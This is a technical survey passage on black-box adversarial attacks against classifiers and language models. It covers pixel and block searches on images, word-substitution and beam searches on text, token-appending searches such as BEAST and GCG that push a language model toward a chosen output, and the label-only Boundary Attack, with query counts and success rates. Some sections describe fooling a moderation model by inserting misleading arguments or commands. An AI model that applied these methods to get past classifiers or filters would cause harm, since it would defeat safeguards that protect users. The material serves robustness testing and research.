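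Simulated annealing beat brute force on one mortgage model, a decision tree, by 97% to 92%. Plateaus might explain the difference, but so might simulated annealing's limit of three changes, one more than brute force was allowed.

Scoring by distance to target features worked less well. For domain names, the targets came from a white-box gradient attack. With these targets, brute force succeeded only 56% of the time and took almost 23 seconds per name. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that some of the targets don't correspond to any real domain name.

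### From single pixels to squares

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 neighbours even if the attacker considers only one new value for each pixel. Querying the model on all of them for one step of hill climbing would take ten times the largest query budget in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. The image attacks from 2016 to 2019 reduced the number of queries by changing what counts as a neighbour.

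Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, still tested pixels one at a time, but only some of them. The first round tests a random 10% of the pixels. For each one, the attack copies the image, pushes that pixel to an extreme value, and measures the probability the model assigns to the true label. It then changes the five pixels that lowered this probability most, all together and by a smaller amount that keeps the image valid. Later rounds test only pixels in small squares around the five changed in the previous round.

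This attack keeps its five pixel changes without checking whether they made the true label less probable. They can make it more probable, because the attack tests the pixels separately and with a different change from the one it then makes. It still raised one network's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 12% to 98%, and successful attacks altered under 4% of the pixels on average.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give limits on the number of queries but no measured counts. On ImageNet, the first round takes about 5,000 queries and each later one at most about 500. Their successful attacks on one ImageNet network changed about 216 pixels on average, which corresponds to 43 rounds and up to roughly 26,000 queries. GreedyPixel (2025) also works pixel by pixel, but it uses the gradients of a surrogate model to order the pixels, so it doesn't have to search the target model for promising ones.

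Moon, An and Song made the neighbourhood much smaller in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019). They noticed that when a white-box gradient attack runs to convergence under an L-infinity limit ε, it changes most pixels by exactly +ε or −ε. Their search therefore uses only those two values. It also divides the image into blocks and changes all the pixels in a block together. On ImageNet the first blocks are 32 pixels wide, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks because each of the three colour channels is divided separately. Switching one block between +ε and −ε produces a neighbour of the current image.

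Every block starts at −ε. The search flips the block that most increases the model's loss and continues until no flip increases it. It then flips blocks back wherever that raises the loss, splits each block into four and repeats. It works through the blocks in batches of 64, so it can start changing blocks before it has scored the whole image.

The search can also save queries by not rescoring every block after each flip. Suppose flipping blocks A, B and C would raise the loss by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. After flipping A, the search queries B again. If B's gain is now 0.25, it still exceeds C's old gain of 0.1, so the search flips B without querying C again. This shortcut is exact only if a block's gain never grows as other blocks flip, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel example that violates this property, in which the gain from one flip grows from 0.57 to 1.43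 after the other flip. They use the shortcut anyway because it works well in practice.

| Attack by Moon and colleagues | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 98.5% | 722 | 237 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 |
| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained network, ε = 8/255 | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 |

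The median of 237 is not much more than the number of coarse blocks, so most of these attacks ended before the blocks became small. Under the same conditions, Bandits, the strongest earlier attack tested, succeeded on 94.9% of images with a mean of 1,030 queries. Bandits estimates gradients from queries, and its results depended much more on its settings than those of the greedy search did.

In the same year, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested one random change at a time instead of comparing neighbours. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at +ε or −ε. It then picks a random square, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and queries the model once. If the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the other labels has shrunk, the attack keeps the square. Otherwise it discards the square and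 tries another.

Each step therefore uses one query, but many steps bring no improvement. If one square in ten helps, finding an improvement takes ten queries on average, compared with 192 for a full scan of the coarse blocks. Each improvement is usually smaller than the best block would give, so the attack needs more of them.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If they start at 5% of the area of a 224-pixel-wide image, they would go from 50 pixels across to 3 over 10,000 queries. Unlike the blocks, they can land anywhere. Under an L2 limit, all the pixels share one budget, so the attack can't change each region independently. Instead, it removes the change from one window and uses the freed budget in another.

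On ImageNet, the untargeted L-infinity version needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous attack, depending on the network. The method never estimates a gradient, so a defence that only hides the gradient doesn't stop it.

### How much local optima matter

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks on images have many local optima. Their local search raises randomly chosen pixel values, keeping each change that doesn't worsen the objective, until the predicted label changes. It then shrinks each change as far as it can while keeping the image misclassified. They ran it from many random seeds on each image, and the runs ended at different perturbations, some better than others.

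That doesn't quite prove the point, because the same search would end in different places even on a linear classifier, where the smallest L2 change is unique. The search stops as soon as the label flips, and which pixels it has changed by then depends on chance. The conclusion is probably right for deep networks, but an attacker needs only an input on the wrong side of the boundary, not the best optimum. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Moon and colleagues' block search fooled slightly more images than a 20-step white-box gradient attack did (48.0% against 47.2%).

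Zarzecki and Arabas also tested general-purpose global optimisers, which work on a whole population of candidates partly to avoid getting stuck. With 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds, one run could use 250,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, most of these methods flipped the majority of labels when each pixel value could change by up to 0.1 or 0.2, but nearly all failed at 0.01. With no penalty on the size of the change, one of the methods, differential evolution, flipped 2.6% of labels at that limit. In those cases, the first perturbation it tried, which was random noise, was enough to flip the label.

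At the same limit, the block search flipped 81% of labels on ImageNet with at most 10,000 queries per image. The comparison is loose because the networks and images differ. But the global optimisers start from independent noise on every pixel, while the block search changes all the pixels in a large patch together, up to the limit. That difference probably matters more than the ability to escape a local optimum.

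## Beam search over words and tokens

Beam width made no difference to Kireev and colleagues' attacks on card transactions, where three changes covered the whole search space. A wider beam has more chance to help with text because there are far more combinations to search. The usual attack on a text classifier replaces words with near-synonyms, and a long review has a hundred or more places to start.

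Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the standard algorithm. They score a changed text x′ as

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′),

where F_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y. A beam search of width b then runs as follows:

1. Start with a beam that contains only the original text.
2. Take each text in the beam and replace each word that is still unchanged with each of its allowed substitutes, one replacement at a time.
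3. Query the model on every new text.
4. If the best-scoring text gets a wrong label, return it.
5. Otherwise keep the b best-scoring new texts as the next beam and go back to step 2. If no allowed replacement is left, stop without a result.

The ranking in step 5 needs probabilities, so this is a score-based attack. (LimeAttack, a later method, runs a beam search with labels only.)

Yoo and colleagues credit beam search in this field to HotFlip, a white-box attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2017. HotFlip uses the model's gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap without running the model on each one, but a black-box attacker has to query the model for every candidate.

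### What a wider beam can find

Suppose a classifier reads "a charming and funny film" and gives it a 0.90 probability of being a positive review. The attacker may change "charming" to "quaint", "funny" to "odd" and "film" to "picture". These are invented probabilities for each combination:

| Words replaced | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 |
| funny | 0.75 |
| film | 0.88 |
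| charming, funny | 0.60 |
| charming, film | 0.68 |
| funny, film | 0.45 |
| all three | 0.40 |

Greedy search replaces "charming" first, then "funny", and flips the label only after replacing all three words. A beam of width two also keeps the text with "odd" after the first round, and in the second round it finds "a charming and odd picture", which flips the label with two replacements. Greedy search uses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 queries, and beam search uses 3 + 4 = 7. Both texts in the beam lead to the same "quaint and odd" version, so querying it only once reduces the beam search total to 6.

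### Counting the queries

If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, each word can be kept or replaced in T ways, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 possible changed texts. A 20-word text with ten substitutes per word has 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰.

A greedy search that changes three of the 20 words needs at most 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 queries. A beam search of width four has only the original text to expand in the first round, so it needs at most 200 + (4 × 190) + (4 × 180) = 1,680 queries.

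Word-importance ranking needs far fewer queries. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the score changes, which takes 20 queries. It then goes through the words from most to least important, tries the ten substitutes for each and keeps the best. Changing three words takes about 50 queries in total.

The gap widens as texts get longer. If the attack has to change the same share of words in a 40-word text, which is six words, greedy search needs up to 2,250 queries, about four times as many as before. Ranking needs about 100, only twice as many. Yoo and colleagues describe query counts as quadratic in the number of words for greedy and beam search and linear for ranking, and their measurements match this.

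Ranking saves these queries by fixing at the start the order in which words are replaced. It doesn't update the order as the text changes, and it can put first a word that strongly affects the model's output but has no damaging substitute.

### The 2020 benchmark

Earlier papers often introduced a new search method along with a new set of allowed substitutes, so readers couldn't tell which had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues therefore tested every search method with the same substitutes. They attacked two kinds of classifier, BERT (a pretrained language network from 2018) and an older LSTM network. The texts were 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 film reviews from the MR dataset, and 1,000 items from SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

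The study uses three search spaces. The first takes substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. The second uses WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms. The third uses HowNet, which describes words by their basic units of meaning. In every space, a substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word, and automatic measures of similarity must stay above 0.9. The search may change each word only once.

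These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Search | GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
| Ranking by unknown token | 33.2%, 187 | 55.3%, 232 | 92.3%, 344 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3%, 259 | 58.2%, 395 | 95.1%, 1,300 |
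| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0%, 2,857 | 65.9%, 5,033 | 95.0%, 10,766 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

Ranking by unknown token replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. PWWS multiplies the effect of that placeholder by the effect of the word's best substitute, so it has to try every substitute before ranking the words. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm each keep a population of 60 texts, which they recombine and change partly at random.

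In the GloVe space, greedy search raised the success rate by about six percentage points over ranking and used four times as many queries. Widening the beam from one to eight added another three points and used seven times as many queries. Particle swarm added four or five points more, with nearly four times as many queries as the width-eight beam. Across the whole benchmark, excluding one extreme case, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as that beam but raised the success rate by only 1.2 points. The genetic algorithm beat the width-eight beam in only one of 15 comparisons.

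These averages include only successful attacks, so they are a poor guide to how many queries it takes to test a model. Greedy search failed on 60% of the Yelp reviews in the GloVe space, and a failed search continues until it runs out of replacements, so the missing runs are probably among the longest. The averages for methods with higher success rates also include more difficult texts. This must explain some of the difference between 187 and 20,279 queries, but surely not most of it.

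Yoo and colleagues also measured success at fixed query budgets. On both kinds of review, ranking methods did better at small budgets, and greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. At the very smallest budgets, choosing words in random order did better than ranking them by deletion, because random order starts changing words immediately, whereas ranking by deletion first uses queries to measure how much each word matters.

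On very short texts, the same overhead makes ranking use more queries than the other methods, the reverse of the order on longer texts. On SNLI with GloVe substitutes, ranking took 22 queries on average, greedy search took 7 and a beam of width eight took 18. Success rates were all between 19% and 20%. The researchers recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences.

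Wider beams changed slightly fewer words. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, the width-eight beam changed 3.2% of the words in the GloVe search space, compared with 3.4% for greedy search and 6.5% for ranking by unknown token. Most of the improvement over ranking therefore came from reconsidering all the words after each replacement rather than from widening the beam.

One possible reason is that replacements interfere with each other less than the "odd picture" example suggests. Yoo and colleagues think the problem may be approximately submodular, and greedy search does well on such problems. Moon and colleagues relied on the same property when they skipped rescoring image blocks.

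### The allowed words matter more than the width

Beam search with a width of eight succeeded against the same model on the same reviews 42.7%, 67.3% or 95.6% of the time, depending only on the search space. The ranking method with HowNet substitutes succeeded almost twice as often as particle swarm with GloVe substitutes and used about a sixtieth as many queries.

HowNet isn't necessarily the better choice for a tester, because a looser search space lets in more texts whose meaning has changed, and a model may be right to change its answer to such a text. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it is reported with the rules for substitutes.

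Synonymous substitutions in DNA follow exact rules. Three DNA letters, a codon, specify one amino acid, and several codons can specify the same one, so an attacker can rewrite a gene without altering the protein. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, used beam search to find such rewrites. Their classifiers distinguished coding sequences of mouse DNA from copies with half the letters randomly changed. The attack changed 9% to 10% of the letters and reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% and a convolutional network's from 90.8% to 8.0%. The task is artificial, but inexact synonyms cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

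The same researchers compared the beam search with random changes to check that the search itself caused the errors. On Yelp reviews, an LSTM was 94.7% accurate on the originals, 94.5% accurate after random changes and 33.2% accurate after the beam search. The researchers attribute the weakness to chance correlations. A language has many words, and most of them appear in few training examples, so some neutral words occur mainly in positive or mainly in negative reviews by chance. The classifier learns these associations, and the search inserts a neutral word associated with the wrong class.

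### Beams that take the words in order

Later attacks combined beam search with word ranking. They go through the words in order of importance and, at each word, try its substitutes in every text in the beam. Each round then tests the beam width times T candidates, regardless of the text's length.

The simplest version of this must replace the current word in every text in each round, even if no substitute helps, and it can't recover a text it dropped earlier. Yoo and colleagues' algorithm doesn't have this flaw. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2021) adds the K best new texts to the existing set instead of replacing it. The original always stays in the set, so the search can skip a word or return to an old version. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) compares old and new texts together and keeps the best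 K overall.

With K = 3 and ten substitutes per word, Zhao and colleagues' method expands one text in the first round, four in the second and seven in the third, which takes 120 queries in addition to those used for the ranking. Zhu and colleagues' version expands one, three and three texts, which takes 70 queries.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method with a width of one succeeded more often than the simple beam with a width of six, on both datasets where they compared the two. The widths aren't equivalent, because their method carries old texts forward and its set gains one text per round. By the seventh round the set contains seven texts, more than the simple beam ever expands at once. The simple beam must also make one change per round, and an attack counts as a failure if it changes more than 25% of the words, so on a 17-word sentence the simple beam has only four useful rounds.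 Carrying old texts forward is clearly sensible, but the comparison exaggerates how much it gains per query.

For long texts, the attack drops the ranking and changes the order of the trials. The first round tries only the closest synonym of each word, the second round the next closest, and so on. With 100 replaceable words and ten synonyms each, a round on one text takes 100 queries instead of 1,000. If this fails, the attack switches to the improved beam.

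Most of the savings seem to come from this. Against BERT on IMDB film reviews, which are long, the attack succeeded every time with an average of 1,313 queries, while particle swarm succeeded 99.8% of the time with 5,246. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time and particle swarm 90.9%, but the attack used slightly more queries (403 against 392).

Zhu and colleagues tested beam width and the source of substitute words separately, on BERT with the MR film reviews. The substitutes come from word vectors, from BERT's suggestions for filling a gap in the sentence, or from both. Zhu and colleagues don't give the beam width used to compare these sources, but the first row of that comparison has the same success rate and query count as their width-one attack.

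| Substitutes | Width | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 1 | 89.0% | 101 |
| Word vectors | 10 | 92.6% | 516 |
| BERT's suggestions | 1 (apparently) | 93.6% | 101 |
| Both | 1 (apparently) | 95.3% | 140 |
| Both | 10 | 97.9% | 650 |

Adding BERT's suggestions gained 6.3 points with about 40 more queries, while widening the beam to ten gained 3.6 points with about 415 more. Generating the suggestions uses no queries because the attacker runs a copy of BERT locally. The suggestions fit the gap better than they preserve the meaning, since "good" and "bad" can fill many of the same gaps. A sentence-similarity filter therefore has to remove substitutions that change the meaning.

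The strictness of that filter greatly affects the success rate. Yoo and colleagues also attacked BERT on MR with substitutes from word vectors, and their width-eight beam succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% for Zhu and colleagues at width ten. The two teams trained their classifiers separately and used different filters, but the obvious difference is the threshold, which was 0.9 for Yoo and colleagues and 0.5 for Zhu and colleagues. In both papers, changing the search algorithm changed the success rate by far less than 70 points.

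### Learning from earlier attacks

A tester who attacks a thousand reviews will replace "great" many times, and can record which substitutes worked. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds such a record to a greedy attack with word ranking, storing how far each substitute lowered the score of the correct label in earlier texts. When the same word comes up again, the attack ranks the substitutes by their average effect and uses the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark. It then queries only the substitutes that have done significantly better than the benchmark according to a t-test, which checks whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain.

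Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the method used an average of 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler, a standard attack that ranks words by the effect of deleting them and then tries every substitute. The savings ranged from about 22% to 47%. They were smallest on the long IMDB reviews, as expected, because the method doesn't reduce the number of queries in the ranking step, which takes at least one for every word it considers.

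Skipping candidates made the attack slightly less successful. The attack that skipped them reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.5% on MR and 11.7% on IMDB, while TextFooler reduced it to 9.5% and 11.2%. The method also relies on learning from earlier attacks, so it suits a tester better than an attacker who has only a single message to get past a filter.

### Word swaps against a newer model

Results from a current system look quite different from those for the older BERT and LSTM classifiers. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions about a text with a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. Web services use Jev to make automatic decisions, such as whether to block a message. Because it returns probabilities, an attacker can rank candidates by score as usual.

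Hu and colleagues ran several searches that only reword the text:

| Change | Search | Query budget | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters within words | greedy | 1,024 | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | greedy, most important words first | 256 | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase of a passage | beam | 64 | 8.0% |

The beam search came last, but it made different changes from the synonym search and had only a quarter of the budget, so the ranking isn't evidence about beam search in general. Successful synonym attacks took a median of 109 queries, and successful character attacks took a median of 578.

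The benchmark is stricter than the earlier ones in two ways. It includes only decisions that Jev gets right, and it counts a flip only if other language models agree that the correct answer hasn't changed. These models rejected 31% of the synonym variants. Even if every rejected variant had flipped the decision, the success rate would have been around 37%, far below the roughly 90% that TextFooler and BeamAttack achieved against BERT. So Jev is probably harder to fool with synonyms than BERT, although the tasks and the sources of synonyms also differ. Eight open models of the same type gave similar results when Hu and colleagues tested them on the variants found against Jev. The synonym variants flipped between 3% and 10% of the models' correct decisions.

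Other kinds of change worked far better on Jev. Inserting a plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2% of correct decisions. Successful attacks that added this sort of content, or a command, needed a median of 24 queries, which is one round of the search.

Searching helped most where each change was weak. On a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, the first proposal flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. For the rewording attacks alone, the first proposal worked only 0.8% of the time.

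### Building a text token by token

An attacker targeting a language model that writes text usually wants a particular output instead of a wrong label. The attacker adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the input and searches for tokens that lower a loss, typically one that falls as the wanted output becomes more probable.

Replacement search takes a great deal of computation here because any token can go in any position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one round of greedy search would have two million candidates. Attacks can cut this number by using gradients, as HotFlip did. Its best-known descendant, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick promising replacements and then runs the model on a sample of them.

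BEAST, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), uses a beam search without gradients. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, reduce it to a short loop:

1. Keep k₁ sequences in the beam.
2. For each sequence, sample k₂ possible next tokens from the language model's own predictions and append each one to a separate copy.
3. Compute the loss of all k₁ × k₂ new sequences.
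4. Keep the k₁ sequences with the lowest loss, and repeat until they reach a set length.

The language model replaces the synonym list by proposing tokens that could plausibly come next. A hypothetical search with k₁ = k₂ = 10 and a length of 12 tokens would evaluate about 1,200 sequences, regardless of vocabulary size. Running the model once on a sequence gives both the sequence's loss and the next-token predictions, so the search needs no separate step to generate candidates. BEAST's developers report that it is 25 to 65 times faster than other optimisation-based attacks, and attribute the speed to not using gradients.

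Researchers often list BEAST among black-box attacks for the same reason, but it needs far more than a label from the model. Step 2 samples from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and step 3 usually needs the probability of the whole target output. The catalogue of such methods in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) lists token-level input and the model's full scores for every token as requirements for BEAST. A chat service that returns only text provides neither probability. A related method, AdvDecoding, samples its candidates from a separate language model, which removes the requirement in step 2 but not the one in step 3.

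Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Each method tried to make a fixed response as probable as possible, in 45 runs per model, and the researchers ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached. They limited computing operations instead of queries, which is reasonable when the tester runs the model locally but makes the results hard to compare with results measured in queries.

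BEAST and AdvDecoding ended up behind most of the gradient-based methods. They did relatively better with less computation, because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. They stop partly because they are designed to finish when the string reaches its set length, which took less than a tenth of the allowed computation.

Lack of gradient access doesn't seem to explain BEAST's weak results. RAL, which picks replacement tokens at random and keeps those that lower the loss, averaged about fifth place, close to GCG, which has full access to gradients. RAL can revise any position until the budget runs out, whereas BEAST never changes a token after adding it, so a poor early choice stays in every sequence built on it.

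Cardoso and colleagues ran into the same limitation in interpretability research while searching for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. If a feature responds to one particular word, a search that can only append may keep repeating that word when changing the text before it would work better. Over 486 features, GCG found the text with the stronger activation 56.4% of the time and BEAST 43.6%. GCG did better in the model's early layers and BEAST in its last ones.

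BEAST and GCG tended to fail on different features, so Cardoso and colleagues combined them in a method called ADAPT. It starts with several independent beams that can insert tokens in the middle as well as at the end, then improves the best results by replacing tokens, partly using gradients. ADAPT beat BEAST on 84.0% of the features and GCG on 70.4%.

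## The Boundary Attack: a random walk along the decision boundary

The Boundary Attack needs only the model's labels, whereas TextFooler, BEAST and the Square Attack need scores to tell whether a change that doesn't yet fool the model is getting closer to doing so. It starts with an image that already fools the model and brings it closer to the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the model is still wrong. When Brendel and colleagues introduced it in 2017, they knew of no other effective label-only attack on deep networks for natural images. An attacker could move away from the original in a random direction until the label changed, but this produced changes orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

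### One step of the walk

Write d for the distance between the original x and the current adversarial image x′. The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every pixel value, and scale these numbers so that together they form a step of length δ·d.
2. Add the step to x′, then project the result onto the sphere of radius d around x. The image has now moved sideways and is as far from the original as before.
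3. Move straight toward x by ε·d.
4. Clip any pixel values outside the valid range and query the model. If the label is still wrong (or still the target label, in a targeted attack), the new image replaces x′. Otherwise discard it and keep x′.

Both step sizes are fractions of the current distance. At a distance of 40 with δ = ε = 0.01, the attack moves 0.4 sideways and 0.4 inward, and at a distance of 1 it moves 0.01 each way. If every step succeeded, about 370 steps would reduce the distance from 40 to 1. The attack needs far more because many steps fail and ε has to shrink.

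An example with two pixel values shows why the attack moves sideways. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), pixel values have no limits, and the model gives a wrong label whenever the second value is above 3. The attack has reached the boundary at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the original. It can't move straight toward the original, because that would take the second value below 3.

With δ = 0.1, the sideways step has a length of 0.5 and can go in either direction around the circle. One direction leads to (3.68, 3.38), which is far enough above the boundary to allow an inward step. With ε = 0.1, that step takes the attack to (3.31, 3.04), which the model still misclassifies and which is only 4.5 from the original. The other direction leads to (4.28, 2.59), which the model classifies correctly, so the attack stays at (4, 3) and draws another sideways step.

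*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the same process using a cone, which is roughly the shape that regions of adversarial examples often have. The attack steps sideways to search for a direction that leads deeper into the cone, from which it can step toward the original again.

### Adjusting the two step sizes

Over a short enough sideways step, the boundary near x′ is almost flat, so about half of all sideways steps should land on the adversarial side. Brendel and colleagues use this to set δ. The attack queries the model after the sideways step, before moving inward, and tracks how often the label is still wrong. A rate well below half suggests that the step is too long for the boundary to be treated as flat, so the attack reduces δ. If the rate is about half or more, it increases δ. Each check requires an extra query.

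The attack adjusts ε in a similar way, reducing it when too few inward steps succeed and increasing it when too many do. In the two-pixel example, the better sideways step from (4, 3) leaves room to move inward by about 11% of the distance. From (0.5, 3), a sideways step of the same relative size leaves room for only about 1%. At (0, 3), the closest point on the boundary, neither sideways step leaves any room. Chen and colleagues state that, in general, progress stops where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle.

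Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as finished when ε has shrunk to zero, which happens at a local optimum. Ten runs on one image ended at essentially two different solutions, at similar distances from the original. At least for that image, the starting point made little difference to the distortion.

The paper doesn't specify exact thresholds, and implementations set them differently. Foolbox, the attack library that contains the reference implementation, starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5. It stops after 25,000 steps by default, or earlier if ε falls below 10⁻⁷, which takes at least 29 reductions. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.boundary* increases the step sizes when more than 50% of recent steps succeeded and reduces them when fewer than 20% did. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recommends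 a success rate of about 50% for both the inward and sideways steps.

Brunner and colleagues found that the original step-size adjustment did more harm than good in attacks with fewer than 15,000 queries, because the success rates were too noisy. They replaced it with a simpler rule that reduces both step sizes as failures accumulate and restores them after a success, or after 50 failures in a row. They also started with a longer sideways step (0.05) and a much shorter inward one (0.002). Each successful step then made less progress, but more steps succeeded and the attack got stuck less often. After about 10,000 queries, however, the attack wasted queries by returning too often to steps that were now too long.

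### Distortion close to that of white-box attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three attacks that use the model's gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction of its gradient's sign. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack runs a long optimisation from several starting points.

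The table gives the median L2 distortion of untargeted attacks, converted from the paper's mean squared changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 250 from ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
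| Carlini and Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The Boundary Attack came first or second in every column, although it used only labels. The comparison may slightly understate the performance of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which ran with its default settings and lost to the much simpler DeepFool in three of the four columns. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's distortion was larger than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack by about 5% on CIFAR-10, 16% on MNIST and 32% on VGG-19.

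These networks are now old, and the results are best read as showing how much an attacker could learn from labels alone, given enough queries. Brendel and colleagues counted each attack's forward passes through ResNet-50, which compute the model's output, and its backward passes, which compute a gradient. They averaged the counts over 20 images.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
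| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

For a black-box attacker, each forward pass is a query. Attacking a single image with 1.2 million queries would take about 11 hours at the rate Google's vision service allowed in 2019.

### Most of the queries go on invisible improvements

The attack takes 1.2 million queries to converge. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier.

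Chen and colleagues measured the Boundary Attack's median distortion on 100 ImageNet images at fixed budgets, again with a ResNet-50. Converted to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, their results are:

| Queries | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 58 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 54 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 27 |

An untargeted change of about two levels out of 255 is hard to see. At convergence, Brendel and colleagues' median change for ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.08 of a level, too little for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different images, but it suggests that over 95% of the queries only shrank a change that was already almost invisible. Those queries help a researcher measure how close the boundary is, but they are of little use to an attacker.

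The later queries achieve so little because, as in the two-pixel example, the room for an inward step keeps shrinking. Each successful step also removes a fraction of an already small distance.

The attack is slow at the beginning too. Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, the median untargeted distortion fell by only 13%, possibly because the attack had not yet reached workable step sizes. That would fit Brunner and colleagues' finding that step-size adjustment works badly at low query counts.

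Targeted attacks take longer to become inconspicuous. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the attack starts from a picture of a Dalmatian and moves toward a picture of a tiger cat while the model still classifies the image as a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people would see a cat with no trace of the dog. But a recognisable image can still be visibly noisy, and Chen and colleagues measured a median change of 27 levels for targeted attacks even after 20,000 queries.

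Brunner and colleagues ran 1,000 targeted attacks on Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, using their own step-size rule. They counted an attack as successful once the typical change was below about 13 levels. The plain Boundary Attack succeeded on 3% of images within 1,000 queries, 17% within 5,000 and 33% within 15,000. Each attack started from the target-class image closest to the original, which probably helped.

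*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) reports less encouraging results from untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. The Boundary Attack's average L2 distortion was 5.98 after about 123,000 queries and 3.77 after about 261,000, compared with 1.94 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These are about 3.9, 2.5 and 1.3 levels per pixel value. A few difficult images can raise an average much more than a median, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the others, but they suggest that some images need far more than 20,000 queries. Cheng and colleagues also object that the Boundary Attack has no convergence guarantee, so an attacker can't calculate in advance how many queries will be enough.

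By default, Foolbox limits the Boundary Attack to 25,000 steps, about 2% of what the attack needed to converge on ResNet-50. A run that reaches this limit without finding a small adversarial change is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Two commercial services

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two image-recognition models from the company Clarifai, without knowing their architecture or training data. One recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the name with the highest score. An attack succeeded if the service returned a different name or none.

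Brendel and colleagues chose several pictures that Clarifai identified correctly, cropped them and reduced them to 100 by 100 pixels. For some, such as pictures with the Shell and SAP logos, the attack found changes as small as those on ImageNet. Most pictures needed much larger changes, with mean squared values between 0.001 and 0.01, or roughly 8 to 25 levels per pixel value. They describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some images and most of the pairs as close to indistinguishable, which seems generous for changes at the upper end of the range.

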